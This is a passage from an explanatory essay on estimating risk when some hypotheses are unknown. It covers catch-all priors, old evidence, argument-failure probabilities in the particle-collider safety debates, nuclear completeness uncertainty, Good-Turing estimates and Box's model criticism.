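The two kitchen hypotheses already share all the probability, so the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated starts at zero, and ordinary Bayesian updating can't raise it. The five tests are what make contamination plausible, but the inspector can't update on them again because Bayes' rule has already taken them into account. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

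Wenmackers and Romeijn offer three versions of open-minded Bayesianism. The "vocal" version gives the catch-all a prior τ and a likelihood x, which remain symbols without values. These symbols appear in every posterior, but they cancel when the inspector compares two stated hypotheses. The "silent" version drops the symbols and states every probability assuming that one of the listed hypotheses is true. They prefer a hybrid, in which the inspector uses the silent version until a new hypothesis comes up, switches to the vocal version only to make room for it, and then switches back.

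The inspector splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The new hypothesis gets a prior as if it had been on the list from the start, and all of that prior comes from the catch-all, so the stated hypotheses keep their probabilities relative to one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn do not recommend giving the catch-all a definite prior, but their vocal version allows it, and numbers make the rule easier to follow. Suppose the catch-all's prior was 10% and the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated gets 1%.

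| Hypothesis | Prior before the split | Prior after the split | Probability of five positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 45% | 45% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Careless kitchen | 45% | 45% | 0.032% |
| Contaminated strips | none | 1% | 100% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 9% | unknown |

Contaminated strips are now about 69 times as probable as a careless kitchen, and contamination has a probability of 98.6% among the three stated hypotheses. With equal priors, as in the original example, the factor would be 3,125 instead of 69.

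That figure holds only if one of the three is true. If five positives have a probability of one half under the remaining catch-all, the catch-all ends up with a probability of 82% and contaminated strips with 18%. If they have a probability of 1% under the catch-all, it ends up with 8%. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their reasoner has only conditional beliefs of this kind, in exchange for leaving room for new theories. This limitation matters little to the inspector, because a fresh packet of strips would settle the matter. It matters more to someone who has to act on the probability that all the stated hypotheses are wrong.

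The philosopher John Earman, who described the procedure as shaving new theories off the catch-all, worried that later theories would receive ever smaller priors. If each new theory took half of what was left of a 5% reserve, the tenth would get about 0.005%. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that a catch-all without a definite prior cannot run out of probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide find this obscure, since a prior with no value sets no limit on what a new theory may take. Earman's worry still applies to an assessor who gives the catch-all a definite prior, but evidence can overcome even very small priors if it arrives before a disaster happens.

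Earman also doubted that shaving could describe scientific revolutions, which bring in radically new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn concede part of this. Their rule adds new explanations for a fixed range of possible observations, and they leave open what to do when that range changes.

### Convergence when hypotheses keep arriving

If an ordinary Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, their forecasts will, with probability one, eventually be right. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an open-minded reasoner has the same guarantee once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, provided the number of new hypotheses is limited. The guarantee fails if people can keep proposing false hypotheses forever.

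The trouble comes from hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose a coin is fair and the reasoner already gives the fair-coin hypothesis nearly all the probability. Any exact sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million under this hypothesis. After the twentieth toss, somebody proposes that the observed sequence was bound to occur and that the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis immediately becomes about as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and the forecast probability of heads rises from 50% to about 70%. Further tosses will discredit the new hypothesis, but by then someone may have proposed another.

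Sterkenburg and de Heide construct an endless series of such new hypotheses that keeps the hybrid reasoner's forecasts from ever settling. Each has a smaller prior than the last, so they all fit within a fixed reserve of probability. The silent version fails more easily because nothing limits the probability it can give to a new hypothesis.

Their solution is to ignore old evidence when judging new hypotheses. The reasoner assigns a new hypothesis the same likelihood on past data as the reasoner's own forecasts achieved, so its posterior starts out equal to its prior and only later data can raise it. The priors of new hypotheses must still come out of a limited reserve of probability. Under both rules, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, the reasoner's forecasts of each next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Their paper leaves open whether forecasts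 of longer sequences of outcomes also converge.

This protection has a drawback, as the food inspector's case shows. Under the new rule, the five positive tests do not count in favor of contaminated strips, which enter at about 1% among the stated hypotheses. Each further positive test multiplies their odds against the careless kitchen by five, so they overtake it after three more positives and pass 99% after six. The inspector can easily test six more dishes, but an assessor who saw the counts in Series B and only then thought of a rising rate would have to disregard the trend that suggested it and wait for more near misses. The original rule uses that trend, which also makes it more likely to favor a hypothesis made up to fit the trend. Neither rule helps if nobody ever proposes the true hypothesis.

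### New possibilities and old ratios

When someone considers a possibility for the first time, philosophers call it awareness growth. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, under which the propositions a person already considered keep the same relative probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn's splitting rule does this too. Keeping them fixed seems a natural default, because merely thinking of a third explanation appears to be no reason to change one's mind about the relative probability of the first two.

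Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the rule because a new possibility can bear on the comparison between the old ones, for example by undermining the evidence that had separated them. In the inspector's case, before thinking of contaminated strips, the inspector considered a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But contaminated strips provide no evidence about the kitchen. If they are 98.6% probable, and the kitchen is equally likely to be careful or careless when they are to blame, the two kinds of kitchen are again almost equally probable, at 49.3% for careful and 50.7% for careless.

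Someone who applied reverse Bayesianism to "careful kitchen" and "careless kitchen" would have kept the ratio of three million. Wenmackers and Romeijn's calculation avoids this mistake only because its first two hypotheses tacitly include working strips. De Canson notes that several philosophers have argued that whether the rule holds depends on how one represents the growth in awareness. An assessor who adds a hypothesis should therefore ask whether it casts doubt on the earlier evidence before reusing the old ratios.

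Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, builds on one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism to produce two more, but keeps the rule as one step in a longer procedure for revising probabilities. The reason for keeping it is that preserving the old ratios between probabilities is the smallest change that makes room for a new possibility, much as Bayes' rule is the smallest change that takes in new evidence.

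### De Canson's defense of the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson allow a catch-all only for people who expect their awareness to grow. De Canson thinks the general suspicion of catch-alls rests on a bad argument. Critics argue that because we do not know what a catch-all contains, we cannot tell how it relates to the evidence and so have no basis for giving it a probability. De Canson denies that this follows from not knowing the contents.

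Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and has considered only that it might be a novel or poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the catch-all hypothesis, that the book is something else, is probably true. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon have a reason to expect that a theory nobody has yet stated will replace their own. Ordinary hypotheses can be harder to judge than catch-all hypotheses. For example, a recipient who has never discussed books with the giver may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry.

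De Canson also argues that catch-alls are unavoidable. The laws of probability require anyone who assigns a probability to rain to assign one to no rain. By the same reasoning, anyone who assigns a probability to "novel or poetry" must assign one to "neither". On this view, the catch-all is an ordinary proposition that a person has not yet divided up. When the recipient learns that short stories exist, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". De Canson describes awareness growth in general as learning to draw finer distinctions.

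These examples make a good case that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior, but they do less to provide a likelihood. A recipient who knows the giver's tastes can infer that the book is probably unusual, but not how heavy an unusual book would be, so weighing the parcel may not help. Similarly, an assessor of Series A could know that one in twenty such models fails without knowing whether the failures tend to begin with 50 quiet periods. Romanovskiy concludes that a workable catch-all should have neither a prior nor a likelihood, and that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail.

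A middle course is to give the catch-all a range of probabilities. De Canson does not develop this option, but finds it curious that several critics of catch-alls recommend ranges for other cases of severe uncertainty. For Series A, the reserve would be between zero and 73%. That range reflects the uncertainty, but it would help a decision maker little unless something else narrows it.

### Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

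In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford examined episodes in the history of science, including nineteenth-century research on heredity, in which scientists eliminated the rivals they knew of and became confident in the theory that remained. Later scientists took seriously, and often preferred, theories that their predecessors had never considered. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of and that are at least as plausible on present evidence. He concludes that we should use these theories to make predictions without believing that they are true.

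Ruhmkorff puts the argument in terms of the catch-all. If there is probably an unstated theory at least as plausible as the best stated one, the catch-all should be at least about as probable as the best stated theory. Suppose the best theory has a probability of 40%, the catch-all 40%, and two stated rivals 10% each. Eliminating both rivals raises the best theory and the catch-all to 50% each. The best theory's probability cannot rise further without evidence against the catch-all, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence against a theory nobody has stated.

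The argument also shows an awkward feature of the splitting rule. When the inspector thought of contaminated strips, the prior of the catch-all fell from 10% to 9%. An assessor who only ever takes probability from the catch-all therefore becomes more confident in the list each time they learn that it was incomplete. Yet finding an important possibility that everyone had missed suggests that there may be more, and Ruhmkorff notes that on Stanford's reasoning the catch-all should perhaps become more probable after such a discovery.

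Ruhmkorff does not accept Stanford's conclusion, because the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, which leaves open whether any exist in a particular field today. The scope of Stanford's argument is also uncertain, since if scientists cannot tell when they have run out of alternatives, nobody can tell which fields still have some. And evidence that a list of alternatives is complete could come in time, for example if a theory remained stable through generations of vigorous attempts to replace it. Ruhmkorff compares today's scientists to masons who will not live to see their cathedral finished, and suggests that in the meantime scientists may reasonably be either optimistic or pessimistic about their theories, partly because some people do better science when they believe their theory is true.

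This practical reason does not apply to safety decisions. Optimism may keep a researcher working on a theory for decades, but in a safety committee it could lead to approval of a dangerous system. Rowbottom's version of the argument suits safety decisions better because it does not depend on predicting that current theories are false. Past oversights are reason enough to ask anyone confident in a theory why they think no serious alternative is missing. Ruhmkorff agrees that producing evidence for this is the main challenge for people who believe their best theories.

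### The no-alternatives argument

Scientists do sometimes offer evidence of this kind. They point out that many capable people have looked for an alternative for a long time and found none. Particle physicists argued in this way for the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s, decades before the Large Hadron Collider detected the Higgs boson. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when a failed search really does support a theory. (This is the philosopher Richard Dawid, not the statistician who proved the calibration theorem.)

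A failed search is not something the theory itself predicts, so the support has to be indirect. Dawid and colleagues introduce an unknown number of alternatives, meaning theories that satisfy the same constraints, fit the same data and make different predictions about future experiments. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail, and the theory that scientists already have is more likely to be right. The proof rests on five assumptions:

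- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failure of the search carries no further information about whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make it more likely that the existing theory is right.
- For at least two numbers that the scientists consider possible, the smaller one makes both failure and the theory's being right strictly more likely, at some level of difficulty that could obtain.

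These imply that a failed search raises the probability that the theory is right, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain.

The rise in probability may be small, because a failed search also suggests that the problem is hard. Suppose there are either no alternatives or many, with equal probability, and that the theory has an 80% chance of being right in the first case and 20% in the second, so its prior probability is 50%. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If many alternatives exist, a search fails to find one 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. If none exist, the search always fails. After a failed search, the probability that the theory is right rises from 50% to 60%, while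 the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues recognize this as the main limit on their argument.

With the same numbers, a failed search would raise the theory's probability from 50% to about 75% if the scientists knew beforehand that the problem was easy, but only to about 52% if they knew it was hard. An assessor who reports that experts looked for further ways a system could fail and found none should therefore also report how often such experts find failures when they exist.

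Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives by looking at similar theories in the same research program. If most of those correctly predicted new results, they probably had few good alternatives, and the same may be true of the new theory. They leave this argument informal. It starts from the same kind of historical record as Stanford's and can reach the opposite conclusion, because some research programs have a record of successful predictions and others of surprises. A field with almost no record gives little support to either conclusion.

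## Estimating the chance that a risk argument is wrong

An assessor who cannot say what a model leaves out may still be able to estimate how often such models are wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this idea to calculations that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Experts who put a risk at one in a billion assume that their argument is sound, but the chance that it contains a hidden flaw may be much larger than that. If so, the chance of a flaw matters more to the overall risk estimate than the calculated figure does.

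### The argument-failure formula

Write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. By the ordinary laws of probability,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts' calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. Readers want P(X), which also depends on the chance that the argument fails, P(not A), and on the chance of a catastrophe if it does, P(X | not A). P(X) can therefore be above zero even when the experts conclude that a catastrophe is impossible, so that P(X | A) is zero.

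Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did occur, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

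Allowing for a flaw in the argument usually raises a very small risk estimate, though it can lower a larger one. With the same two guesses, a reported risk of 10% would fall to 9.99%. But a reported risk of one in a billion can hardly fall. Even if a flaw meant that the catastrophe could not happen at all, the estimate would drop only to 0.999 in a billion, and nearly every other assumption would raise it. For the same reason, the correction lowers estimates that are very close to 100%.

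A reserve with a high risk attached raised the estimate for Series A in the same way. P(X | not A) is as hard to estimate as the catch-all's likelihood. A reasonable starting point is the risk the assessor would have estimated before reading the argument, since a worthless argument should not change that estimate. P(not A) is somewhat easier to estimate, because records exist of how often experts make mistakes.

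### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts commonly ask whether their model is right and whether its parameters, such as failure rates, have the right values. Ord and colleagues find this too crude because it overlooks errors in the underlying science and in the arithmetic. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and calculates a probability from the model. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, which means that they predict the relevant features precisely enough for the purpose, even if they are not exactly true.

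With T, M and C standing for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

P(C) is not conditioned on the other factors because someone can do correct arithmetic on a bad model. An assessor who gives the three factors probabilities of 99%, 95% and 99% should give the whole argument about a 93% chance of being correct.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century, he calculated from the planet's temperature and heat conduction that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years. Physicists in Kelvin's time did not yet know about radioactive decay, which generates heat inside the Earth. A physicist who ignored radioactivity today would be making a modeling mistake, because the theory now includes it.

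Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954, was a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant physics but left out one ingredient's contribution, that of lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were leading scientists who knew how dangerous the test was, so neither expertise nor high stakes rules out such a mistake.

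Calculation errors can be much simpler. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody keeps reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use rates from elsewhere. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found in 2007 that journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound.

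Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can be fatal. Ord and colleagues doubt that risk analysts are many orders of magnitude better at arithmetic, and they consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets have found error rates of around 88%.

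These figures do not all measure the same thing. Most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding or copying, and correcting such an error would rarely change a verdict from safe to dangerous. An assessor who counts them as argument failures needs a much smaller P(X | not A) than one who counts only serious flaws. Either definition works as long as the assessor uses it for both P(not A) and P(X | not A). Multiplying a rate for trivial errors by a risk that applies only to serious flaws would greatly exaggerate the danger.

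People's confidence in their own judgments is a poor guide to P(not A). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong 10% of the time. Experts can also be overconfident. When seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

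Any number an assessor picks from such evidence is somewhat arbitrary, but leaving out the second term amounts to setting it to zero, which none of this evidence supports. Instead of picking one number, an assessor can show how the total risk depends on the choice. The table below starts from a reported risk of one in a billion and gives the total risk for different values of the two unknowns.

| Chance that the argument has failed | Risk if it has failed: 1 in a million | Risk if it has failed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if it has failed: 1 in 10 |
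|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The results differ by a factor of almost a million, so no single one is a reliable estimate of the risk. But in seven of the nine cases the total is more than ten times the reported figure. Anyone who relies on that figure needs a reason to think a catastrophe would be extremely unlikely even if the argument were wrong.

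### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply their method to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up, some people worried that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets until the whole Earth was consumed. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars have survived them.

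Dar, De Rujula and colleagues refined this argument in 1999. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move fast, so it would be less likely to interact with anything than the slow strangelet that a head-on collision in a machine could leave. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be. They calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

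Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. That is over a million times the estimated risk, though it is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of X. The possibility of failure would add less to the risk than the estimate itself only if P(X | not A) were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

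The cosmic-ray argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would find their own planet intact. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

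This case supports Ord and colleagues' point that P(not A) is far from negligible, since experts had overlooked a gap in an argument that was central to RHIC's safety assessment. But it also weakens part of their argument, because the corrected version of the safety argument gave an even lower limit on the risk. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) has to reflect how often that happens.

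The debate then moved to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some critics feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the arguments for safety changed:

- In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole.
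- In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could.
- In 2003 a CERN group concluded that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through a process called Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed.
- In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation cast doubt on Hawking radiation, and CERN commissioned further work.

The result was a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues praise for combining several arguments. Giddings and Mangano first argued that several physical theories imply rapid evaporation. If those theories are wrong, they argued, a black hole would be dangerous only if it could shed its electric charge, because cosmic rays would otherwise have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago. Known physics suggests that a black hole that cannot evaporate could not shed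 its charge either. If that is wrong too, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument limits the harm if the ones before it fail, but three arguments are worth much more than one only if their weaknesses are different. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a thousand. If they also shared an assumption that had a 1% chance of being false, and all three failed whenever it was false, the chance of losing all three would be about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

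Johnson gives reasons to doubt that the arguments were fully independent. All five members of the group that CERN set up in 2007 to assess the LHC's safety were physicists from its own theory division, and one of them was Mangano. Half of the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research, so disinterested experts would have been hard to find. People who have the same training and employer, and who all want the machine to run, may make the same mistakes, though Johnson does not conclude that the LHC was dangerous. Ord and colleagues recommend that outsiders repeat the calculations, and that one team look for dangers while another makes an objective assessment, with each criticizing the other's work. They think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

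Ord and colleagues assessed the LHC by working backwards from an acceptable level of risk to the value that P(X | not A) would need to have. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, P(X | not A) must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and called for more analysis. A physicist might reply that there are good reasons for a much lower value, but would then have to state them. Working backwards is also a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because it shows people what they would have to believe to go ahead.

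### Whether the argument forbids too much

Ord and colleagues argue that demanding such low probabilities would not prohibit everyday actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one will not destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could do this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The colliders differ because physicists had described specific ways in which switching on the machine could end in disaster, and leaving it off carried no matching danger. The formula also allows a remaining chance of argument failure if it is small enough for the stakes.

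This answer depends heavily on judging which mechanisms are plausible. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. Price accepts that any practical reply to the objection must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. For advanced AI, Price thinks the objection is irrelevant because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

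Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument may be mistaken, but show that this makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take the reported figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure. When two estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, the higher one dominates the average unless its weight is tiny.

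Price recalls, for example, that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Someone who gave the managers' figure a 90% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 10% would have estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The crews died on two of the 135 shuttle missions.

### Out of sight, out of mind

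Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment, first published in 1978, which suggests that reading a list of dangers is a bad way to start estimating the chance that it is incomplete, though readers usually start that way. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes and each cause into further causes, to show why a car might fail to start. The tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

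They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and to estimate how many delays each branch would explain. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one of two pruned versions, each missing three of the main branches. The instructions warned both groups that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Removing a branch from the diagram does not stop cars from failing in that way, so its share should have moved to "all other problems", but very little of it did. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

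| Who answered, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in the first version and 28% in the second, and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. The mechanics did better, moving about 41%. The groups were small (16 to 29 people saw each pruned tree), but a second study found the same effect. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore reduce the estimate of the total risk as well as the share given to unlisted causes.

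Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three proposed explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people do not think of causes they are not shown. Credibility concerns how far people trust the tree. Someone who believes that an expert drew it may infer that anything missing is unimportant. That inference would be reasonable for a reader, but not for the experts who drew the tree. For example, an AI developer that rates its risks from its own list of pathways cannot treat the list as independent evidence that nothing important is missing.

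An assessor can reduce the problem by estimating the share of unlisted causes from how much earlier lists missed, before looking at the current list. Simply doubling or tripling the figure that people give for "other" would be a mistake, because nothing suggests that the correction for cars would suit other systems.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear regulation

Nuclear engineers have faced incomplete fault trees for decades. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt in an American reactor. Three years later a review committee, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, wrote "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues also mention a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the electrical cables for the plant's safety systems ran close together.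 An analyst who had treated failures of the five systems as independent would have considered this almost impossible.

Regulators now use the term completeness uncertainty for the uncertainty that comes from risks missing from the analysis. The current guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, which uses fault trees and similar diagrams to estimate how often accidents will happen. The NRC still listed this edition as the latest in August 2026, but it may not stay current, because the proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is part of a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations.

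The guidance treats known and unknown gaps differently. If the gap is known, such as earthquakes or accidents while a reactor is shut down, the operator can extend the analysis to cover it or do a bounding analysis, which makes pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing risk is small. Suppose that an omitted hazard strikes a plant at most once in ten million years. If the operator assumes that it would always damage the core, the hazard adds at most one in ten million per year to the frequency of core damage. *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the NRC's guide to judging proposed changes at a plant, classes an increase in that frequency as very small if it is below one in a million per year, which is ten times higher.

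Nobody can do this for a hazard that nobody has thought of. The same guide acknowledges that the size of completeness uncertainty is difficult or even impossible to determine. The NRC relies on safety margins and defense in depth, which means several layers of protection that work in different ways, rather than asking operators to invent a probability. These layers should keep hazards from starting an accident, prevent damage to the core if an accident does start, contain the radioactive material if the core is damaged, and protect people nearby if some of it escapes, for example through evacuation. The guidance also calls for monitoring so that operators can find and correct problems the analysis missed.

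In the argument-failure formula, better checking reduces P(not A), while defense in depth reduces P(X | not A). A containment building can hold back radioactive material even when no analyst foresaw how the accident would begin. The layers need to be independent, as the Browns Ferry fire showed, so the NRC tells operators to guard against single causes that could disable several systems at once. It also says that risk assessment results should not be the only basis for judging whether the layers are well balanced. Otherwise, an operator could use an incomplete analysis to justify removing protection meant to cover its gaps.

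This approach suits an industry that can build physical barriers and knows roughly what they have to contain. A decision maker still has to judge how much protection is enough, and that judgment implies a view about how large the unlisted risks are.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

A record of past incidents can sometimes be used to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, a colleague from wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If a company has recorded 60 incidents and sorted them into 14 kinds, 6 of which have occurred only once, the estimated chance is 6/60, or 10%.

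The reason comes from comparing each incident in the record with the other 59. For 54 of the incidents, another of the same kind appears among the rest, but six were the only ones of their kind and would have looked new to someone who had seen only the others. If the incidents are independent and the probability of each kind stays the same, comparing the next incident with the 60 on record is nearly the same as comparing one of the 60 with the other 59.

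Let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i. The probability that kind i first appears in the nth incident is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the chance that the nth incident is of a new kind is the sum of this expression over all kinds. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n incidents is n times the same sum. Dividing the observed number of such kinds by n therefore estimates that chance correctly on average. The method doesn't require knowing how many unseen kinds there are or what they are like.

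The estimate depends on how people classify incidents. If the company's staff had combined the six one-off kinds into three broader kinds with two incidents each, no kind would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would have fallen from 10% to zero. Staff should therefore settle the categories before they look at the result. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past. The assessor of Series A could not have used it to foresee the threshold, because that record contains no incidents to classify and because crossing the threshold changes the probabilities.

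Most importantly, the estimate uses only counts and does not measure severity, so the 10% could consist entirely of harmless glitches or could include a disaster. A kind of accident that makes up one incident in 10,000 would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, even if it could do more harm than all the others combined. It would also be risky to assume that new kinds will be no worse than the old ones, because a company's own records can't include an accident that destroyed the company.

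## Box's model criticism and predictive checks

In George Box's model criticism, the assessor compares the data already in hand with the model's predictions. The assessor can do this without having thought of a better explanation and, unlike when setting aside a reserve of probability, without guessing how often models fail.

### Errors that matter

Box argued in his 1976 paper *Science and Statistics* that all models are wrong and that making them more elaborate will not produce a correct one. He concluded that scientists should look for the errors that matter for their purpose before worrying about minor ones.

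The model for Series B could have both small and large errors. Suppose every fault causes two near misses in quick succession. The counts then vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, and the 95% interval for the rate should be about 1.4 times as wide. An assessor who only needs to know whether the system has a handful of near misses per period or hundreds can ignore this. Assuming a constant rate is a more serious error for anyone planning for the next period, because the estimate lags behind the rising counts. That error is harmless to a manager who wants to know the average number of near misses staff investigated per period over the whole record.

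Box described scientific work as alternating between estimation and criticism. In estimation, scientists assume that the model is adequate and use the data to learn about its unknown quantities. In criticism, they drop that assumption and look for conflicts between the model and the data, then revise the model and estimate again. Box (1982) argued in *Ecumenism in Statistics* that Bayes' rule completely solves the problem of estimation and can also help scientists judge which of several models is most plausible. But its conclusions are always conditional on a model, so it cannot do the most essential part of criticism.

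Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, made this a rule. They held that analysts should rely on the posterior only after checking the data against the model's predictions and finding that the check does not discredit the model. Statisticians disagree about whether such checks are compatible with Bayesian reasoning, but Little, in *Calibrated Bayes*, recommends using Bayesian inference within a model and frequentist ideas to assess it.

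### What the posterior leaves out

Box gave the formal reason for this division of labor in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A model implies a joint probability for each hypothesis H and data set D, which splits into two factors:

P(H, D) = P(H | D) × P(D)

The first factor is the posterior, which analysts use for estimation. The second, which they use for criticism, is the probability the model assigned to the data before anyone saw them. This probability is the bracketed sum in Bayes' rule. Because the rule divides by it, the posterior does not show how well the model predicted the data.

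Every constant rate makes ten counts of exactly four about 2,900 times as probable as the counts in Series B. The two records still lead to the same posterior, which therefore hides this difference.

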